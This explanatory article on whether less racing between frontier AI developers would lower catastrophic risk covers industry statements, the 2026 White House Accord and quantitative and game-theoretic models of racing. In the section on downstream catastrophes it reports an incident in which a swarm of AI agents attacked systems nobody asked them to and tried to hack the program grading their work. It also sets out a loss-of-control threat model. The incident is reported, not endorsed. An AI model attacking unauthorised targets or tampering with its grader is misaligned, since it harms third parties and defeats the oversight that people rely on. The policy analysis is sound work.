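# How much would less racing between AI developers lower catastrophic risk?

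## What is being claimed about the AI race and catastrophic risk?

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and they compete with Chinese developers. The companies compete for customers, investors and staff, while governments treat a lead in AI as a source of economic and military strength. During 2026, many people inside the companies argued publicly that this competition makes a catastrophe more likely and that developers need a way to slow down together. How much a joint slowdown would reduce the risk is a separate and harder question.

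### Racing and its two effects

Racing, or racing dynamics, is competition in which a developer or state gains by reaching a capability before its rivals, and so is pressured to move faster or spend less on safety than it otherwise would.

Suppose two developers, A and B, finish models of similar ability in the same week. Three more months of testing would show whether either model tries to break out of its test environment, and both companies would like to run the tests. If both do, neither loses ground, but if only A does, B takes the customers, uses its sales to raise money and starts on its next model three months earlier. B faces the same risk if it tests alone. Both may therefore release immediately, though each would have preferred that both wait. Martin applies this reasoning to Anthropic and OpenAI in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), an article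 for the Council on Foreign Relations. In Martin's account, the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

Racing can raise risk in two ways. It can bring a dangerous capability forward, giving everyone, including governments and outside researchers, less time to prepare. It can also lead a developer to put less effort into safety at any given speed, for instance by moving safety researchers onto products. For example, suppose a developer without rivals would take 24 months to reach some capability, with 100 people working on safety throughout, for a total of 2,400 person-months of safety work. Competition that halves the time would cut the total to 1,200, and moving half of the safety staff to other tasks as well would cut it to 600. A speed limit alone would restore the 24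 months but not the staff, so the total would rise only to 1,200.

How racing can be reduced also depends on who is racing. The US government can impose a common rule, meaning a limit on the speed of development that binds every developer, on the companies within its reach. No authority can impose one on both the United States and China, so limiting both depends on agreement and on each side's ability to check what the other is doing. Easing one race can also intensify the other. A rule that slows every American company by six months reduces the pressure between them, but it also shortens any US lead over China by six months unless China slows down too.

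### The catastrophes at issue

In this debate, a downstream risk is a catastrophe that racing allegedly makes more probable. Loss of control over AI comes first on most lists. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading their work. One target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Racing could raise this risk because finding such faults before release takes time.

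Misuse is a different danger because the AI does what its user wants. The usual examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons. Martin cites an Anthropic report on users in unnamed countries who tried to use Claude for research that could help build bioweapons. Safeguards cost money, delay releases and sometimes turn away legitimate customers, so a developer under competitive pressure has a reason to cut back on them.

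The risks of concentrated power and war between states come more from the race between governments than from the race between developers. In January 2026, as Semafor reported, Amodei warned that autocratic states could use powerful AI for repression, and argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace them yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. War could start because a government that expects AI to give its rival a decisive military advantage may act before that happens. A simple call to slow down doesn't address these two risks well, because they depend on who is ahead as well as on how fast everyone is moving.

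### Three separate claims

People who worry about the race often run together three claims:

- Racing raises risk.
- Removing racing would lower risk a great deal.
- A particular intervention, such as a speed limit or an audit rule, would lower risk a great deal.

To support the claim that racing raises risk, one need only show that competition leads developers to take some dangerous chances they would otherwise have avoided. But evidence that a developer took such chances does not establish that competition was the cause. For example, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Competition may explain this, but so may overconfidence or poor management, which could also affect a company with no rivals.

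Whether removing racing would lower risk a great deal depends on how much danger would remain without it. If very capable AI is so hard to control that even a patient developer with no rivals would probably fail, then racing could make matters worse and removing it could still help only a little. Amodei and his critic Mowshowitz differ on roughly this point. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, holds that with the right choices people can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that careless developers could make the risks much worse, but considers even the standard of care that Anthropic aims for woefully inadequate.

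A claim about a particular intervention needs evidence on the intervention itself, including how much racing it would remove and how likely it is to take hold. The mathematician Olle Häggström, for example, regards the race as extraordinarily dangerous but is scathing about Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving future ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe course is to stop. An intervention can also help for reasons unrelated to racing. An outside auditor may catch a fault that even a company with no competitors would have missed, which would not be evidence of how much racing contributes to the danger.

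A claim that less racing would lower the risk "a great deal" could refer to an absolute or a relative reduction. The baseline is the probability of a catastrophe if racing continues as it is. The absolute reduction is the baseline minus the new probability, in percentage points, and the relative reduction is that difference divided by the baseline. If a measure lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 7 per cent, the absolute reduction is 3 percentage points and the relative reduction is 30 per cent. Someone who puts the baseline at 1 per cent could accept the same relative reduction but would expect an absolute reduction of only 0.3 percentage points, a tenth of the benefit.

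### What people in the industry have said

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They add that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, which means deliberately delaying the date at which AI of a given capability arrives. They want the option to slow down but do not ask anyone to use it yet.

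That text describes racing as an obstacle to slowing down but does not estimate how much it adds to risk. Some signatories go further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" in which no actor is willing to stop alone. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, worries that international competition will leave less and less room for error.

In September Amodei went from asking for the option to slow down to asking for a slowdown. He writes that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make loss of control, misuse and economic disruption more acute. He also writes that if slowing down gave developers even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used it for alignment (making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend), "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes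 seriously wrong". This claim is about the effect of extra time rather than of less competition, and it depends on how developers use that time. "Greatly" could also cover a wide range of percentage-point reductions.

Amodei does not think extra time was always so valuable. When others called for a pause in 2023, he saw little point, because the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to doing human psychology with bacteria. His view changed because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because of the summer's incident. His plan has three steps:

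- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

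Within a day, according to Martin, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed that the pace was a problem.

In the November essay, Amodei turns the plan into an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also defends Anthropic's place in the competition. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company that shows safe practice is possible attracts staff and customers, and rivals copy it. He concedes that this works best when the company is in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz reads this as an admission that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence,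 and drawing others into that race, to spread its safety practices.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, between Amodei's two essays, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title refers to AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for the technology. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the terms in detail. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

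- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that hack systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

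The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump described the Accord as morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

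The Accord addresses how much safety work companies do at a given speed of development, but it doesn't limit that speed. If every signatory keeps its word, none gains an advantage over the others by skipping an audit, which could ease part of the competitive pressure. A company that breaks its word faces no legal penalty under the Accord. Amodei told reporters that the document was only "a start", while Basu describes David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and former White House AI czar, as treating it as mission accomplished.

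### The case against a common rule

Sacks had already responded to the September essay by arguing that if the heads of AI companies believe they are moving too fast, they can slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports him asking why they need the government's permission to do so. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline AI companies. A company that must pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to be careful however fierce the competition, and courts can make it pay without officials deciding how quickly a technology may advance. Suspicion of the companies' motives strengthens the objection, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, the use of rules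 to protect established firms from competitors.

Others doubt that competition and safety conflict. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the signing of the Accord that trust and innovation are not in conflict, because companies earn trust through safety. On that view, customers punish unsafe products, and a developer that cuts corners loses the race. The argument is most convincing for faults that customers can see before they buy, and weaker when the harm falls on people who did not buy the product, as it would in a biological attack.

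Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does too little to deter it from risking a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

Anthropic's conduct since then gives both sides some evidence about whether a company can slow down alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that besides the 14-day wait, the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Sacks can fairly say that a company managed to slow down without a law and that investors did not punish it. But Anthropic's voluntary wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone, as one would expect if slowing down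 hurts a company more when its rivals do not slow down too. The share price is weak evidence in either direction, since AI stocks fell in September after the joint calls for a slowdown.

Some critics share Sacks's suspicion of the companies but draw the opposite conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse. Karpf calls the current contest for market share and investors' money a recipe for the worst possible outcomes, but also observes that Anthropic is currently winning it and objects to letting the industry police itself.

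## How is an estimate of the risk reduction put together?

Amodei, Mowshowitz and Karpf all think that racing makes AI more dangerous, but they could expect very different results from the same limit on the speed of development. Splitting the expected benefit of an intervention into separate numbers helps show where such views differ.

### Four numbers multiplied together

The simplest estimate is a product:

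expected fall in risk = baseline probability × attributable share × fraction of racing removed × probability that the intervention takes hold

The attributable share is the fraction of the baseline probability that would disappear if racing stopped and nothing else changed. The other two numbers are how much racing the intervention would remove once in force and how likely it is to come into force and stay there. The result is the intervention's leverage.

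Suppose an analyst puts the baseline at 20 per cent and thinks that racing accounts for half of it. A proposed law would remove 30 per cent of the racing, and there is a 10 per cent chance that governments will pass and enforce it. The expected fall in risk is then:

20% × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.3 percentage points

The estimated reduction of 0.3 percentage points is the average of two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the law takes hold, the risk falls by 3 points, from 20 to 17 per cent, and if it fails, the risk stays at 20 per cent. If racing causes half the risk, ending it altogether would lower the risk by 10 points, which is 33 times the 0.3-point estimate. A campaigner deciding whether to work on the law should use the 0.3 points, while a legislature that can certainly pass and enforce it should use the 3 points. Even 0.3 points is about one chance in 330 of preventing a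 catastrophe, which may justify a good deal of effort.

Public health researchers estimate the benefits of reducing a harmful exposure in much the same way. *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* describes a common approach, which is to multiply the fraction of a disease attributable to an exposure by the amount of that disease in the population. When an intervention would reduce the exposure without ending it, researchers can use a "potential impact fraction". *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study, uses one to compare the disease expected at current and lower levels of smoking, other things being equal. Epidemiologists can observe many smokers and non-smokers, but nobody can observe many worlds with and without a race to build AI.

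### What the product assumes

The product assumes the benefit is proportional to the racing removed, so that removing 30 per cent of the racing removes 30 per cent of the risk it causes. This could easily be wrong. If a test that would catch a dangerous fault takes three months, a rule that gives developers one extra month may achieve almost nothing, while three extra months might prevent a catastrophe. But if the most dangerous faults are also the easiest to find, the first few extra weeks could bring most of the benefit.

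What counts as 30 per cent of racing also depends on how racing is measured. In the earlier example, competition cut development from 24 months to 12 and the safety staff from 100 to 50, which reduced safety work from 2,400 person-months to 600. A rule that restored 4 of the 12 lost months would remove a third of the racing as measured by time. But with the safety staff still at 50, it would restore only 200 of the 1,800 lost person-months, or a ninth of the racing as measured by safety work. An analyst has to choose one measure and use it for both the attributable share and the fraction removed.

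Removing all racing may not be a sensible point of comparison. *Population attributable risk of key modifiable risk factors associated with non-exclusive breastfeeding*, a study of Nigeria, calls completely eliminating an exposure unrealistic, so it also estimates the effect of a reduction that earlier evidence suggests is achievable there. An estimate for AI could also use an achievable reduction, but someone would first have to find a period or an industry with weaker competition that resembles frontier AI closely enough for comparison.

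The product also leaves out side effects, both harmful and helpful. If the law in the example shortens the US lead over China and so adds 1 percentage point of risk, its benefit when it takes hold is 2 points rather than 3. A failed attempt could also add risk. If developers rush to release models before the law arrives, and this adds 0.2 points of risk in the 90 per cent of cases in which the law then fails, the expected benefit drops from 0.2 points to 0.02. A helpful side effect would be an auditor catching faults unrelated to racing.

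The four numbers may also depend on one another. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, accidents have made the danger obvious, the baseline risk is 35 per cent, and the law has an 18 per cent chance of passing. In the other, AI has turned out fairly safe, and the two figures are 5 and 2 per cent. The averages are still 20 and 10 per cent, but the expected fall in risk is now 0.48 percentage points instead of 0.3, because the law is more likely to pass in the future where the risk is higher. The numbers can also move in opposite directions, since a stricter law removes more racing but is less likely to pass.

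Finally, the estimate needs an end date. *Causal models in epidemiology* notes that the usual formulas for attributable fractions cannot account for an exposure that only brings forward a case of disease that would have happened eventually. Racing could bring forward a catastrophe in the same way. If AI would escape human control in 2029 with racing and in 2034 without it, removing racing would prevent a catastrophe before 2030 but would not change the probability of one before 2040. The five-year delay would still be valuable, but an estimate of the total risk would not show it.

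### From a multiplier to a share

People often express the effect of racing as a multiplier, as in "racing makes a catastrophe three times as likely". If the multiplier is m, the risk without racing is the baseline divided by m, and the fraction that vanishes is:

attributable share = 1 − 1/m

A multiplier of 2 therefore gives a share of 50 per cent, a multiplier of 5 gives 80 per cent, and a multiplier of 10 gives 90 per cent. People who disagree widely about the multiplier can still roughly agree about the benefit. With a baseline of 20 per cent, removing racing altogether lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if the multiplier is 2 and by 16 points if it is 5. *Attributable risk from distributed lag models* gives the same formula for a harmful exposure that is either present or absent. It defines attributable risk by comparing a population with the same population in an imagined situation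 that is identical except for the exposure.

For exposures that vary in degree, the same work uses a more general formula based on the logarithm of the relative risk. Its result can differ considerably from an estimate that assumes proportionality. Suppose racing multiplies the risk by 5, and the logarithm of the risk rises in a straight line with the amount of racing. Removing 30 per cent of the racing then lowers the multiplier from 5 to about 3.1, so the risk falls by 38 per cent. The simple product, which assumes proportionality, would give 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 per cent.

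Attributable shares can add up to more than 100 per cent, because a catastrophe may need more than one cause. For example, if a catastrophe would happen only when a developer is in a hurry and its managers also ignore a warning, removing either cause would prevent it, so each has a share of 100 per cent. The Canadian smoking study makes the same point about the causes of a disease. Racing could therefore explain much of the danger even if poor management explains most of it.

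A single multiplier can't describe the effect of racing for everyone, because the highest possible value depends on how dangerous a person thinks AI would be without racing. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI would carry a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe even without racing. If racing multiplied that risk by 5, as someone else might claim, the probability would be 150 per cent. The largest multiplier this forecaster can accept is about 3.3, which would make catastrophe certain.

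### Why hazard works better than probability

The remedy is to apply the multiplier to the hazard, which is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the example of a hazard of 1 per cent a month. Over a year it adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The probability of a catastrophe during the year is slightly lower, at about 11 per cent, because a catastrophe in March leaves nothing for the April hazard to act on. In general, a cumulative hazard H gives a probability of:

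P = 1 − e^(−H)

Hazard has no upper limit, so multiplying it never produces a probability above 100 per cent. For the forecaster who expects a 30 per cent risk without racing, the cumulative hazard is about 0.36. Five times that is 1.78, which gives a probability of 83 per cent. Hazards from separate sources can also be added together, unlike probabilities. Two independent dangers that each have a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe have a combined chance of 84 per cent.

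Halving the hazard roughly halves the probability of catastrophe only when that probability is small. A 75 per cent risk, for example, leaves a 25 per cent chance of survival, the same as going through two equal stages with a 50 per cent chance of surviving each. Halving the hazard has the same effect as removing one stage, so the risk falls to 50 per cent. If the risk starts at 10 per cent, halving the hazard lowers it to about 5.1 per cent.

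| Baseline probability | Probability after halving the hazard | Probability after cutting the hazard by four fifths |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 29.3% | 12.9% |
| 75% | 50.0% | 24.2% |
| 95% | 77.6% | 45.1% |

Halving the hazard lowers the risk estimate most, by 25 percentage points, for someone whose initial risk estimate is 75 per cent. Someone with a lower estimate has less risk to remove, while at 95 per cent the hazard is so high that half of it would probably still cause a catastrophe.

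The choice between the two methods makes little difference to the earlier example. If racing causes half of the hazard and the law removes 30 per cent of the racing, the hazard falls by 15 per cent. With a baseline risk of 20 per cent, the risk then falls by 2.7 percentage points if the law takes hold, compared with 3 under the simple product. The gap is wider with a baseline of 75 per cent, where the simple product gives a fall of 11 points and the hazard calculation gives 6. In both cases, the chance that the law takes hold should multiply the fall in probability rather than the hazard, because the law either takes hold or it doesn't.

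Calculating with hazard can also be misleading. A person may put the risk at 75 per cent because they are unsure whether very capable AI can be controlled at all, a fact that is already fixed. Suppose they see a 25 per cent chance that there is no danger and a 75 per cent chance that AI is so hard to control that the cumulative hazard is 6, which makes catastrophe almost certain. Halving the hazard then lowers the overall risk only to about 71 per cent. Two people who both put the risk at 75 per cent can therefore expect very different benefits from the same reduction in racing.

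### Where the numbers come from

Some forecasters estimate the probability of catastrophe in two scenarios, one in which the race continues and one in which a policy restrains it. In a worked example that Gan uses, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the risk at 75 per cent at full speed and about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The difference of about 35 percentage points combines the baseline, the attributable share and the fraction of racing removed, so forecasters do not have to define a unit of racing. But it also includes any benefits of the policy that do not come from reducing competition.

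A calibrated model takes more work. The modeller writes equations for how developers choose their speed and how danger builds up, chooses values for the unknown quantities so that the model reproduces certain targets, and then changes one thing, such as the reward for arriving first. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built such a model. Its targets include the AI Futures Project's 75 and 40 per cent, so it provides no independent evidence about how dangerous full speed would be. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario rather than estimates of catastrophe risk.

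A model is useful because other people can examine its assumptions one at a time. Gan assumes, for example, that half of the normal rate of safety learning needs no computing power set aside for safety, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share set aside. Quadrupling that share therefore makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. A reader who finds this too pessimistic can change the assumption and recompute the result.

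A table of assumed effects is the quickest method. It lists the ways racing might do harm and the policies that might help, with a percentage or a multiplier beside each. The figures may come from data, a stated argument or a guess, and the table looks the same in each case.

### A table-built estimate

According to the "Racing Dynamics Impact Model", a page on the Longterm Wiki (an online reference work about AI and the long-term future), racing reduces safety investment by 30–60 per cent and makes alignment failure 2–5 times as likely. The page also rates some possible interventions as "90%+" effective. Language models write the wiki's pages, and a percentage without a citation may be a guess by Anthropic's model Claude.

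By the conversion above, a multiplier of 2–5 means that racing accounts for 50–80 per cent of alignment failures. If the baseline risk is 20 per cent, removing racing would lower it by 10 to 16 percentage points. This assumes that all of the baseline risk comes from alignment failure, and that the same proportion of failures ends in catastrophe with or without racing. Estimating the effect of racing on misuse would require a separate multiplier.

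If racing causes alignment failure only by lowering safety investment, the two headline figures also imply that safety spending is remarkably effective, which few people would accept without evidence. Pairing the low ends of the two ranges means that a 30 per cent cut in investment doubles the chance of failure, and pairing the high ends means that a 60 per cent cut multiplies it by 5. For both to be true, the chance of failure must rise roughly with the inverse square of investment. If the same relation held for increases, doubling safety investment would lower the chance of failure by 70 to 74 per cent. Racing may also cause failures in other ways, for instance by shortening the time available, but then the multiplier needs separate support.

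An outsider would find it hard to check the figure for investment. One of the sources the page names is the AI Index, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). In the newer edition, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* counts notable models, publications and patents. It finds that industry produced over 90 per cent of notable models in 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, training time, model size or the amount of training data for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers rarely report how frontier models perform on tests of responsible AI. None of these findings measures how much more companies would spend on safety if they had no rivals.

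The wiki's page gives low confidence to the observability of safety investment, so a range as specific as 30–60 per cent seems too precise. Outsiders have to measure this investment indirectly. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, an analysis from January 2026, uses the companies' publications as a proxy but warns that their connection to actual safety investment is dubious. A company can publish a great deal of safety research while rushing its tests, or do careful work that it keeps private.

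EA Crux Project's *Racing Intensity*, another page of the wiki, presents the same figures as if they were findings, giving the model's 30–60 per cent and 2–5 times at the end of a passage that begins "Evidence shows". According to the same passage, safety budgets fell from 12 per cent of research and development spending to 6 per cent. Even if that is accurate, it does not establish that safety work was cut, let alone that racing caused the cut. If total spending tripled over the same period, a company that halved the safety share would be spending 50 per cent more on safety than before.

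The wiki's rules for authors help explain how such numbers arise. Longterm Wiki's *Model Style Guide* tells authors to include "key conclusions with quantified estimates where possible" and to say what share of total AI risk each problem represents. Its example summarises the same racing model differently, giving a 60–80 per cent probability that racing reduces safety investment by 30–50 per cent. That is a weaker claim, because it leaves a substantial chance that the true effect lies outside the range. But the guide also allows authors to conclude that a result is highly uncertain, and it warns against multiplying probabilities as if they were independent.

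The risk reduction implied by a "90%+" rating depends on what the rating measures. Suppose the baseline risk is 20 per cent, racing accounts for half of it, and there is a 10 per cent chance that governments adopt the intervention. If 90 per cent is the fraction of racing removed, the expected fall in risk is 0.9 percentage points. If it is the chance that the intervention works once adopted, and a working intervention removes 30 per cent of racing, the expected fall is 0.27 points. A reader who takes "90% effective" to mean that the intervention removes 90 per cent of all the risk would expect a fall of 18 points.

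## Why would competition make developers accept more risk than they want?

A claim such as "racing makes alignment failure 2–5 times as likely" needs a mechanism. The prisoner's dilemma that Martin describes is one, but each side makes a single yes-or-no choice, so it can't show how much extra risk developers would accept. Philosophers and economists have therefore built models in which developers choose how careful to be or how fast to go. In all of these models, competition adds danger under some conditions. Their results differ on whether greater danger slows developers down, whether it is safer for rivals to know more about each other, and whether having fewer developers is always safer.

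### Safety as the price of winning

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

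A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the task was. A team considers lowering its safety level by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ. But a team that is one of n equals would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, a loss of ε/n. Cutting safety pays until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at:

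s = μ/(en), or total safety if μ is at least en

No team can then do better by changing only its own safety level, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

When two teams are bitter rivals, with e = 1 and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 1/2, so the risk is 50 per cent and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose total safety, each would expect 0.5. But if only one team switched to total safety, it would win just one time in eight and its expected payoff would drop to 0.125, so both teams keep accepting more risk than they want.

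With five bitter rivals instead of two, the risk rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Lower enmity (e) reduces it. For two rivals, cutting e from 1 to 0.75 lowers the risk from 50 to 33 per cent, and cutting it to 0.5 removes the risk. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because differences in skill then matter more and a team gains less by skimping on precautions.

We can learn little from these figures about how much of the real danger comes from racing. The model assumes that any team willing to go slowly enough can be completely safe. A team with no rivals gains nothing by cutting safety, so it would choose s = 1 and face no risk. The share of risk attributable to racing is therefore 100 per cent, whatever values one picks for the other quantities. Someone who thinks, like Mowshowitz, that even careful developers might fail would have to add to the model a risk that remains at s = 1.

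### Splitting a budget between speed and safety

Precautions also take money, staff and computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Speed raises a firm's chance of arriving first, while safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays arrival. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry as a whole puts more of it into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

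In the model, once the number of firms passes a critical level, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI becomes negative because the danger outweighs the prize, yet the firms still race. Dziuda says in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why they might sincerely want a common rule.

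The critical number also matters for limits on computing power. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses at the critical number. With fewer firms than that, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms put some of them into safety, so a cap on computing power could delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrived. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The economists also see a use for a cautious, publicly funded developer, and for any way a firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, since its rivals would slow down too.

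### A catastrophe that hits everyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes the reasoning about unavoidable harm further and concludes that the size of a catastrophe does nothing to deter racers. Two players can deploy AGI worth V, at a cost of I. It is safe with probability p and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The player who deploys first is the leader, and the follower gets a share S of the value if all goes well. Their expected payoffs are:

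leader: p(1 − S)V − (1 − p)D − I

follower: pSV − (1 − p)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − p)D, is the same in both, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following.

Suppose AGI is worth 20, costs 10 to deploy and is safe with probability 0.8. Suppose also that each player loses 100 in a catastrophe and that the follower gets no share of AGI's value. The leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20, so each player would rather lead. Leading beats following whenever AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe rises to 1,000, the lower threshold doesn't change but the upper one rises to 262.5, which makes the region ten times as wide.

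A greater danger can speed up the race if each player trusts itself more than its rival, so the people most worried about catastrophe may have the strongest reason to hurry. Suppose a player believes its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, deploying first cuts the player's expected loss from 30 to 20. That gain of 10 covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy first however little AGI was worth. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

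Sharing the prize reduces the pressure to race. In the example, if the follower gets 40 per cent of the value, both thresholds become 62.5 and the suicide region disappears. Tan also proposes making the leader liable for the harm, which penalises unsafe deployment but not waiting.

The result depends heavily on comparing only leading and following. If neither player deploys, both get zero, which is better than losing 14 or 20, so a player confident that its rival would wait would also wait. Tan assumes the race is already under way and the rival will go ahead. He contrasts this with earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who model the choice before a race begins and find that mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

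In this example, the share of the risk attributable to racing can also depend on how much AGI is worth. If AGI is worth 20, a lone developer would not deploy on these terms, so racing accounts for the entire 20 per cent risk. If it is worth 50, a lone developer might deploy too, and racing could then add risk only by leaving less time to raise the probability of safety above 0.8.

### When danger slows developers down

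Danger does restrain developers in models where one firm stopping can lead its rival to stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance their technology until each decides to stop for good. The hazard rises as the technology advances and disappears once both have stopped. Each firm sees immediately if the other stops, and both keep profiting from what they have already built.

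A firm in this model weighs the growth in its profits against the hazard of losing them all. In one of the paper's examples, progress raises the value of a firm's technology at a rate of 0.3 per unit of time. If its rival stood still, the firm would also gain market share, which would add 0.5 to the growth rate of its profits. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by about half per unit of time. The firms can continue until it reaches 0.8, the sum of the two gains. Because both firms advance, each one's share stays at one half, so neither gets the gain in share that motivated it to continue.

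By that point the cumulative hazard is 1.5, which gives a 78 per cent chance of disaster. If neither firm could take market share from the other, both would stop when the hazard reached 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 22 per cent. The contest for market share therefore accounts for 72 per cent of the risk in this example, and the rest comes from the profits that a firm would pursue anyway. Gan similarly separates the contest from impatience and from the harm that one firm's risk does to others in his calibrated model.

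The 72 per cent figure depends on how much market share a firm gains by pulling slightly ahead, which nobody has measured for AI. If that rate is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the chance of disaster with competition is 39 per cent, and competition accounts for 44 per cent of that chance.

Raising the hazard in this model can lower the total risk. If the hazard starts at 0.4 instead of 0.2, it reaches 0.8 in half the time. The firms stop by then, so the chance of disaster is at most 63 per cent rather than 78.

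Assuming that companies decide to stop for good is unrealistic, because they can slow down one year and speed up the next. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at its own fixed rate. Both firms face a common hazard when AI capabilities exceed the level that safety research can handle, and no danger otherwise. The firms can race at full speed forever or pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

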